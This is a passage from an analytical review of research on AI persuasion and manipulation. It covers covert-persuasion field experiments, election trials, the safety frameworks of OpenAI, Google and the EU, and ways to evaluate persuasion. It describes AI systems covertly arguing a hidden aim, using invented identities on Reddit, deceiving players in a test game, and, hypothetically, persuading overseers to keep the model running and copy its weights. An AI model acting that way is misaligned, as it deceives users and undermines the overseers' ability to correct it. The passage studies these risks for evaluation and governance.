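The average effect of a persuasive message on a population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on those people. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who received at least one argument for the assigned side by about 51 percentage points. If a covert argument had been as persuasive as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual average was 0.034, which implies an effect of about 0.07 on the people who received an argument.

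The tenfold gap therefore combines a twofold gap and a fivefold one. About half the group received no clear argument, which halved the average effect. For the other half, the arguments were about a fifth as effective as the open conversation. Fading can't fully explain why the arguments were less effective. Among people who had an opening for a UBI conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect.

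A likely reason is that the covert assistant typically wrote only 54 words about UBI when it mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also found that people whose earlier chats suggested more openings for UBI received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but did not change their views more. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the study was too small to detect a doubling of such a small effect.

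Secrecy by itself does not seem to have been the problem, since a chatbot can evidently persuade people without revealing its aim once they are discussing the right subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid two groups of participants to discuss social media with an assistant. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other group's gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

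Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. In an extreme example from May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

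Even though the assistant in the experiment was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 standard deviations. But they trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so a company that looked only at usage might see little reason to stop the covert persuasion.

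### What the participants had agreed to

Participants gave informed consent before the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The design depended on participants not knowing the topic or timing of the persuasion. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. An alert system let the researchers step in if a conversation became sensitive or unsafe.

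This resembles the consent that staff give to occasional phishing tests. It respects autonomy better than saying nothing, but it is much weaker than consent to have one's own assistant argue against one's views. The warning may also have put people on their guard, in which case the same instruction would work better on unsuspecting users.

Researchers in Zurich tested accounts run by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them, without users' consent. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. The high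 success rate is consistent with the role of exposure in persuasion, since everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear opposing arguments.

### Chatbots in real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that conversations of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100 in the American trials, more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) says it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings.

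Kalla also co-wrote a laboratory study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This is compatible with the field experiment, because everyone in the laboratory trials received the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure and doesn't examine whether people consider the outreach legitimate.

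Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost per persuaded voter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They tried to account for both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon (2026) gives their figures as $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

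In an invented example, a campaign pays $5 in advertising for each voter who starts a conversation with its chatbot, and 8 in every 100 of them change their minds. A hundred conversations cost $500, so each persuaded voter costs $62.50. If voters lose interest and the advertising cost doubles to $10 per conversation, each persuaded voter costs $125 and the chatbot becomes worse value than ordinary campaigning. The chatbot's replies cost almost nothing in either case. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to be persuasive, and harder still to change a view the person already holds.

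Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters had some trouble getting that attention in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of such campaigns. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. If the chatbot changed the minds of 21% of everyone who replied, the same share as in the open UBI conversation, the campaign would gain about 360 votes. If it persuaded only people in long exchanges at that rate, the campaign would gain 36 to 71.

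Tadepalli argues more broadly that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rates, because many things affect an election and watching an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with a chatbot. Even a real effect of one point would be hard to detect when polls were off by four.

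He also cites the poor reach of the influence operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, but the Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread much further.

Linch is less certain than Tadepalli and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking. Experiments may overstate these persuasive abilities by using stakes of less than a pound, or understate them because researchers can't ethically test a model's most harmful persuasion on people. Linch's best guess for 2026 is that AI's ability to persuade, in the broad sense, is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem limited. Judging by visible effects is a reasonable way to weigh conflicting evidence, but it would miss influence that works because nobody notices it.

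### When a small average can matter

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But the assistant argued against everyone's existing view, so their figure of 1 percentage point does not translate directly into an election result. A company that wanted UBI to win a referendum could gain votes only from people who did not already support it, about 40% of the participants. If covert persuasion won over 1% of these people, it would add 4,000 votes in an electorate of a million and change the margin by up to 8,000. At 3.7%, the top of the plausible range, it would add almost 15,000 votes.

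Such a company would also avoid most of a campaign's costs, because it already has its users' attention and would only have to change an instruction. It could also go further than the experiment by training the model to persuade or giving it slanted sources. The researchers reply that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions. Such audits would work best against a company that treated all its users alike. In the experiment, the assistant argued in opposite directions depending on what each person already believed, so an auditor would have to pose as users with different beliefs.

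The low average effect is less reassuring about fraud, where an attacker needs to deceive only a few people. If a scammer's chatbot writes to 100,000 people and deceives one in a thousand, the average effect is tiny, but there are 100 victims. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. Such an operation can succeed by persuading a single recruiter.

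People who ask for advice also bring up the relevant topic themselves, which users of the UBI assistant rarely did. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, where hidden aims had a large effect, every participant consulted the agent about the choice it was trying to influence. Users of companion apps may likewise talk every day about their fears and relationships, so a chatbot trying to influence those parts of their lives would rarely have to change the subject. Eight weeks of occasional remarks about an economic policy are little evidence of what such a chatbot could do.

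In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) counts sustained relationships and social engineering as persuasion. He considers persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, partly because it could help an AI system take power. His forecast that AI will soon surpass the best human persuaders goes well beyond the evidence from present models. But the argument from scarce attention is weakest in the case that alignment researchers fear. An engineer who supervises an AI agent has to read its reports, so nearly all overseers receive its arguments.

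## OpenAI, Google and the European code on whether to set a limit for manipulation

If AI persuasion could become as dangerous as Linch fears, developers should want to know how persuasive a model is before they release it. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a given level. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited how persuasive a model could be. The company removed that limit in April 2025, and five months later Google added one for manipulation. OpenAI's published rules have since covered manipulation again because of the European Union's code of practice, but they don't set a limit for it.

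### How OpenAI graded persuasion in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace. Strong persuasion usually takes a person a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce any persuasive content within its ability at almost no cost.

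| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Like an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Campaigners and scammers would gain a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
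| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | The model would be a weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. In one of OpenAI's examples, staff rate a newly trained model high for persuasion. They hold back the release until safeguards lower the rating to medium, and they protect the model against theft because foreign disinformation groups might want it.

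The framework gave examples of possible tests. Several would measure changes in political opinion, including one in which people talk over a long period with a digital "friend". Others would count how many people the model persuades to donate to charity, install a browser extension or type their password into a fake login page. In other tests, the model would try to persuade OpenAI employees to run code with a hidden flaw or to copy the model's weights to a new location.

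Among these examples, ethicists would recognise their fears in the digital friend, security specialists in the fake login page, and alignment researchers in the employee who copies the weights. OpenAI said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency, but a single grade for all of them could hide large differences, for example if a model were very good at befriending people but bad at defrauding them.

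The upper levels were also hard to test. In the British trials, AI out-persuaded champion debaters, so the best models of 2026 are probably above the standard for medium, but that doesn't make them country-wide change agents. OpenAI didn't define that term, which presumably means someone like the leader of a mass movement. Such a leader's influence depends on followers, timing and press coverage as well as words, so researchers could test the speeches in a randomised trial but not the movement as a whole.

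### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without explaining which criteria they fail.

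A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion has several such paths. A chatbot might talk an employee into giving attackers access to a power grid, or help a campaign inflame a conflict until it turns deadly. People could intervene at many points along these paths, but the criterion requires only that a path exists.

OpenAI defines *severe* harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A bank's chatbot that manipulated each borrower into paying an extra $930 in interest would have to manipulate about 215 million people to cause $200 billion in losses. A manipulated election would count only if it led to harm on this scale, for example by causing a war. The Delphi study's scale treated the global collapse of democracy as catastrophic in itself, so persuasion would qualify more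 easily under that scale. Neither OpenAI's definition nor the Delphi study's counts a loss of autonomy.

A risk is *measurable* if tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. Trials can measure shifts in opinion quite precisely, but Google DeepMind's studies found weaker effects on behaviour than on beliefs, and researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk people into something disastrous. Persuasion probably fails this criterion more clearly than any of the others.

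A risk is *net new* only if the same people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. Propaganda and fraud are old, but nobody in 2021 could have held a separate, well-informed conversation with each of a million voters for a small sum. Because the criterion includes scale and cost, there is a good case that persuasion meets it.

Finally, people must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. Most measured effects do not meet this condition. In the British trials, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months, and Costello and colleagues could reverse theirs with a second conversation. But the consequences can outlast the beliefs. An election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and a company cannot recall model weights that an employee has given away.

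Since a risk has to meet all five criteria, OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion is defensible. Its decision to drop the category altogether is harder to understand. The same framework introduced "research categories" for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria, including those that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there but left out persuasion, even though persuasion fits that description well.

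Parts of the old category remain in the framework under other names. The research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. The framework therefore still covers much of what concerned alignment researchers, but it no longer covers influence operations or the exploitation of individual users.

### What OpenAI relies on instead

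OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements. The first is the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, which prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including influence operations.

The framework adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI therefore supported legislation in Florida and California on the origin of AI-generated content, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from. Such records could help expose a forged video, but they would do little for a borrower who already knows she is talking to her bank's chatbot.

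OpenAI can change the Model Spec whenever it likes. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a new version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the company does not appear to have weakened the document as a whole.

The misuse investigations support both sides. They exposed the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026, but only after news outlets had been publishing the Iranian articles for more than a year. A persuasion test before release would probably not have prevented this, because the operators mainly needed a model that could polish articles and write emails to editors, and no company would withhold a model for being able to do that.

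### The dispute over dropping persuasion

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Her objection is close to the ethicists' argument from autonomy, and it is hard to fit into a framework whose threshold for harm is thousands of deaths. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies were giving risks lower priority just as models seemed to be getting close to posing them.

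An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable. He thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than weapons or cyberattacks. A recipe for a nerve agent has few innocent uses, but much of what people want from a chatbot is the ability to explain an issue convincingly. He concluded that OpenAI could deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service.

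Others distinguished manipulation from persuasion. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises much of the new version but accepts the removal of persuasion. It expresses some concern about models' capacity for manipulation and deception, but less about their ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had considered only persuasion that was "mundane and reversible". The only technical reason he could find for excluding persuasion was the criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the purpose of that criterion, since a company can sometimes deal with a harm after it starts. But he thought harm from persuasion might go uncorrected, because the people who would have to act could be persuaded not to.

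Suppose a model convinces a company's managers that it is harmless and that the employees who disagree are incompetent. The harm is reversible in principle because the managers could still shut the model down, but they no longer want to, and they may have removed the people who would have told them why they should. Mowshowitz thinks this danger begins well below OpenAI's old critical level. He also doubts society could respond to a model at the critical level, even with advance warning.

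There is little evidence that present models have such power. Mowshowitz argues that a preparedness framework should track a danger before it arrives, even if present models are not dangerous. But the framework would still need a way to recognise the danger as it approached, and OpenAI's old levels offered little help in identifying abilities between holding a good conversation and creating a national movement.

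The anonymous researcher's argument is stronger against a release limit than against further research. If persuasion is too vague and too hard to test, a company can't sensibly block a model because of a test score. It can still pay for better tests, as OpenAI promised to do for its research categories. Keeping persuasion among those categories would have answered much of Mowshowitz's objection without committing OpenAI to a limit it didn't know how to apply.

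### Google's threshold and what follows from it

In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it has "powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

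"Systematically" presumably excludes a model that once succeeded with an unusually suggestible person. "Additional" excludes harm that would have happened anyway. "Expected" normally means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of harming a million people counts as 10,000 expected victims. Google would therefore not need to wait for anyone to suffer. The wording doesn't define how large a change must be to count as substantial, or how much harm counts as severe.

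Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated that April, explains how the company applies such levels. Staff run "early warning evaluations" before the first public release of a new frontier model. A company representative told Axios that the evaluations for manipulation include tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google also sets an alert threshold to warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

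If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually by adding safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. This flexibility makes sense because an early threshold may turn out to be too cautious, but it also means that crossing the threshold does not commit Google to any particular action.

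Before releasing a model that has reached the critical level, Google reviews a safety case, which is a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. It must also judge that the weights are adequately protected against theft. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

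The threshold is therefore a condition on release rather than a ban. Google may consider which other models are publicly available when it judges the remaining risk. If equally capable rivals have few safeguards, it may conclude that its own model adds little danger. This could matter a great deal for persuasion, because the study in *Science* showed that even a small downloadable model can be made about as persuasive as an older commercial one.

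The April update also introduced lower "tracked" levels, which cover less extreme harm from weapons and from AI research and misalignment, but not from manipulation. Google classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. A model that misled its overseers for its own ends would fall under misalignment, where Google tracks stealth and situational awareness. Google has separated the concerns of security specialists from those of alignment researchers, much as OpenAI did, but it has kept a threshold for both.

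Google's threshold has at least led to regular tests, such as its 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, including a section on independent external testing. Its chapter on misuse safeguards evaluates protections against cyberattacks and weapons but has no corresponding section on manipulation.

### The European code and OpenAI's missing tiers

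The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. The code is separate from the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5 of the Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament had complained about an earlier draft that changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary.

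The final code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It describes the risk as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target can be a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions. Including decision-makers brings the code closer to the alignment researchers' concern, because a model might need to persuade only one minister or one senior engineer.

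Signatories must write a safety framework, evaluate their models and work out how each risk might lead to harm. They must set measurable risk tiers, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on the model. They must also report serious incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code and also serves as the framework that California law requires. It defines harmful manipulation as a risk from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the code's, this definition does not mention beliefs or high-stakes decision-makers, and all its examples are of the kind that security specialists study.

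OpenAI's chapter on risk tiers includes a heading for harmful manipulation but sets no tiers under it. It also names no test or evidence that would show a model had become more dangerous in this area. For cyberattacks, the company gives three tiers, with examples of what a model can do at each. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand.

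Setting no tiers is consistent with the 2025 decision, but the size of the harm can no longer explain it. Under the new document, a single incident is severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the earlier threshold of hundreds of billions. If a bank manipulated a million borrowers into paying $930 each, the total would fall just short of $1 billion, assuming all the loans counted as one incident. OpenAI's main reasons for setting no tiers are now that the subject is new and that it expects monitoring to work better.

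Newness alone is not a convincing reason for OpenAI to leave out tiers for influence operations, because it could have written tentative ones, as it did for loss of control. It has three tiers for that risk, most of which it calls exploratory, and they grade deception. At the lowest tier, a model deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection by many kinds of tests. At the highest, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

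The missing tiers are also hard to reconcile with the code's requirement for measurable tiers. However, the public document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

OpenAI may change its Preparedness Framework again. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. A break-in by one of OpenAI's models and the hacking ability of another, Astra, prompted the rewrite, and neither gives the company a particular reason to restore persuasion to the framework. In September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework's threshold for cyberattacks in *Path to Astra*.

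Anthropic took a position between those of OpenAI and Google in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. As a signatory of the European code, it too has to assess harmful manipulation.

### What an outsider could check

| Rules | What would trigger action | What an outsider could check |
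|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A high or critical rating for persuasion | Whether a model is as persuasive as an article or an ordinary person, but not whether it matches a "country-wide change agent" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Signs of misuse after release | Whether the operations OpenAI exposes are real, but not how many it misses |
| Google, 2026 | An alert threshold, then a critical level | How far a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but not whether the change is "substantial" or the harm "severe" |
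| EU code | Risk tiers that each developer sets | Whether a developer has published tiers, while the AI Office can check the reports behind them |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No stated level of manipulation | That there are no tiers |

Google's approach lets outsiders check the most, since independent researchers could repeat its human studies. But this would check only the measurements, not the decision Google bases on them. Suppose the researchers found that a new model made 60% of people reverse their view of a railway policy, compared with 31% of those who read cards. Google could accept these figures and still hold that the model was far from the critical level, because support for a railway is not severe harm.

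Google and universities might also be testing different products. Google tries to find out what a model can do with extra tools and computing power, while a university usually gets the public version with its safeguards on. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can sometimes test models without those safeguards, so it can better check claims about capability.

A rule that outsiders could fully check would have to include a number. For example, a company might promise to delay release if a model told to promote a bad investment increased the share of people choosing that investment by 20 percentage points compared with a neutral chatbot. Anyone with access to the model and enough money for a trial could test that. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer might train its model to pass that one test. But a developer that wanted to release a model that had failed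 would at least have to explain why in public.

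## Whether one set of measurements could serve all three communities

A company that promised to hold back any model above a certain level of manipulation would need an agreed way to measure that level. So far researchers have mostly built their own tests, which differ in almost everything that affects the result.

| Test | Audience | What the researchers counted | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
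| DC Weekly survey | 880 American adults | Agreement with an article's claim | Articles the site had copied before it used AI | One article |
| Hidden aims (Sabour and colleagues) | 233 people | Switches to a harmful option | A neutral AI agent | At least ten turns per decision |
| British trials in *Science* | 76,977 British adults | Points of agreement | No persuasive conversation | About nine minutes |
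| Contest with human experts | 6,923 people | Points of agreement, pence donated | Human persuaders and a control group | One conversation |
| Google DeepMind's studies | 10,101 people in three countries | Changes of belief and behaviour, replies with manipulative cues | Cards that favoured one side | At least five exchanges |
| Anthropic's study of analysts | 50 analysts | Decisions that matched the agent's view | The opposite coin flip | About an hour |
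| Covert persuasion | 3,160 American voters | Views on universal basic income | The same assistant without a hidden aim | Eight weeks |
| AISI incident | A programmer and other strangers | Actions outside the exercise | None | Three days |

These measurements give each community only part of what it needs. Alignment researchers want to know about people who supervise AI, but the closest evidence comes from 50 analysts working on invented data. Security specialists worry about whole populations, but nobody measured whether an operation had changed a population's views. Ethicists can use Google DeepMind's count of manipulative techniques, but it covers only conversations between a chatbot and people who used it once.

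### Five kinds of evaluation

Gausen sorts evaluations of AI influence into five kinds, in rising order of complexity and cost. The cheapest are refusal benchmarks, which can be repeated for every new model. Researchers send a model a list of requests, such as writing a message to make somebody's mother feel guilty about moving away, and count how many it refuses. These benchmarks miss influence that nobody openly asks for. For example, a bank that tells its chatbot to sell five-year loans is making an ordinary request, but in Google DeepMind's studies, giving a model a goal was enough to produce some manipulative cues.

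In simulated conversations, a second model plays the user for many turns. This takes more computing time, but it can reveal a chatbot that begins with sound arguments and then tries to make the user feel guilty for hesitating. According to Gausen, refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are the most common measurements because researchers can run them regularly. Both mainly show the model's side of the exchange.

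Expert red-teaming takes skilled people's time, but it can find weaknesses that a fixed list of requests would miss. An expert who spends two days getting a model to run a romance scam has shown that the model can run one, but not how often ordinary users would encounter this behaviour. The test also can't establish whether a victim would send money, because the expert knew the romance was false.

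Monitoring real use has the opposite strengths. Chat logs show what people choose to talk about, which mattered a great deal in the eight-week study of covert persuasion. But they exist only after a company has released the model, they lack a randomly assigned comparison group, and they don't record what happens after the chat ends. The bank may see a borrower thank its chatbot for the advice and never learn that she regretted the loan. Reading private conversations also raises ethical problems.

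Gausen calls randomised trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on people. Her institute's month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots shows what cheaper methods miss. The researchers altered the models' internal workings to set how strongly each one encouraged its user to bond with it, then followed 3,500 people. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the strongest attachment, so comparing only the coldest and warmest would have missed the peak. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time, which is all a single-session test would have recorded, but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

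Such trials are expensive and slow. The 3,160 participants in the covert persuasion study could each earn $4 a week, or about $101,000 in total over its eight weeks, not counting the cost of recruiting them or running the assistant. Developers have often replaced the tested models by the time results appear. Linch notes that before the contest with human experts came out in June 2026, studies had covered only models from the 2024 and 2025 era.

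Researchers can avoid some of this work by recording human behaviour once and reusing the data. For its RealityTest benchmark, AISI gathered 3,152 questions that about 750 people would ask to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Anyone can put those questions to a new model and check whether it admits to being an AI. The questions are realistic and the test is easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure how people would react to an evasive answer.

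### Simulated people as a cheap substitute

Researchers could run a persuasion trial in an afternoon if a language model could also stand in for the person being persuaded. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The models shifted opinions in 82.2% to 98.8% of trials, far more often than human experiments would suggest.

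No human took part in those trials. A language model played a voter and rated its support for a proposal, such as a ban on disposable plastics, from 1 to 10. The model under test argued for the opposite view over several turns, and the voter gave a new rating. Any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, even a change from 2 to 3 that left the voter still opposed to the ban.

The British trials, by contrast, report how many points people moved on average compared with a control group. A success rate of 98.8% can't be converted into that unit, and without a control group nobody knows how often the voter would have changed its rating anyway.

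The bigger difference is the listener. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rates partly to training that rewards language models for pleasing users and gives them all much the same helpful personality. They then trained two models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour and a reward for holding their position. The average shift in opinion fell by 62% in one model and 49% in the other. If training can cut a voter's susceptibility by about half or more, the success rate measures that susceptibility as much as the persuading model's ability.

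In 2025, the Shanghai team compared 8,913 people with a simulated voter on the same nine topics. The simulated voter was OpenAI's o4-mini, with starting opinions patterned on those of the participants. On average, models moved people in the intended direction in 51% of conversations and the simulated voter in 76%.

| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
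| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated results would not correct them, because the gap between simulated and human results varied by model. GPT-4o succeeded twice as often with the simulated voter as with people, while o4-mini, whose simulated voter was a copy of itself, did about equally well with both. The simulation was still somewhat informative, since the same models came first and last in both tests. But across all nine models that took both tests, the rank correlation was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

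Even the human figures overstate the models' influence. About 15% of people moved away from the side Claude Sonnet 4 argued for, and about 28% moved away from Qwen's. Some of them may have reacted against the argument, but people also change a rating for no particular reason, and that probably explains some of the "successes" too.

Rankings also changed with the task. In 2026, ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate of the ten models at reversing attitudes (82.2%) but the highest (94.4%) in a second test, where the voter only had to support or oppose a measure. I would use simulated people to find conversations worth testing on humans, not to estimate how many humans a model would persuade.

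### How far results vary with the set-up

Results also differ among human trials. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 behind to 0.09 ahead, so there was no detectable difference. But chance would not explain about 76% of the variation among the results. AI apparently did better than people in some set-ups and worse in others.

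The researchers considered whether the model, the format (a conversation or a single message) or the topic explained the variation between studies. None was significant on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of it. With the other two held constant, AI's performance relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations, and 0.22 lower on politics than on health. For comparison, the open argument about universal basic income moved people's views by 0.36.

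These figures come from fitting six quantities to only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the fit may be misleadingly good. The figures are also doubtful because all the tests of GPT-3 models used single messages, all the tests of Claude models used conversations, and none of the studies involved a conversation about health. Yet the fitted formula implies that GPT-4 would beat a human by 0.44 standard deviations in one. It also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4. The analysis is decent evidence that the set-up matters, but much weaker evidence about which features matter most.

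Tadepalli uses the meta-analysis to explain why the newest studies, which test leading models in live conversation, find AI more persuasive than people. There is some support for the role of conversation but not for that of newer models, since the formula puts Claude 3.5 and 3.7 below both generations of GPT. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the analysis provides little evidence about the models that later beat champion debaters.

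Linch compares two tests of the same model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had it write arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and paid contractors to rate them against human ones, which placed the model at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and these reached about the 98th percentile. The accounts' invented identities or the forum's willing audience could have raised their score, and OpenAI's test included neither.

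### One deception game for 35 models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the test fixed and changing only the model. The UK AI Security Institute has done this by giving the same deception game to 35 models released from 2024 to 2026. A player holds secret information and has an incentive not to share it if the partner is an AI, so an AI can gain by passing for a human. Gausen reported in December 2025, after games with 16,000 people, that AI systems were better than humans at getting players to reveal their secrets.

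Repeating the same game makes models easier to compare, because the topic and rating scale stay the same. Scores can still shift if the players change. People who have used chatbots for two more years may recognise one sooner, which would make a new model look weaker than it is.

An invented example shows how to correct for this. Suppose a 2024 model got the secret in 50% of games when it was new, and a 2026 model gets it in 55%. If the researchers run the old model again in 2026 and it now succeeds in only 40% of games, the real gap is 15 percentage points, not 5. The old model must still be available, which is easier to guarantee if researchers can download its weights than if a company may withdraw it.

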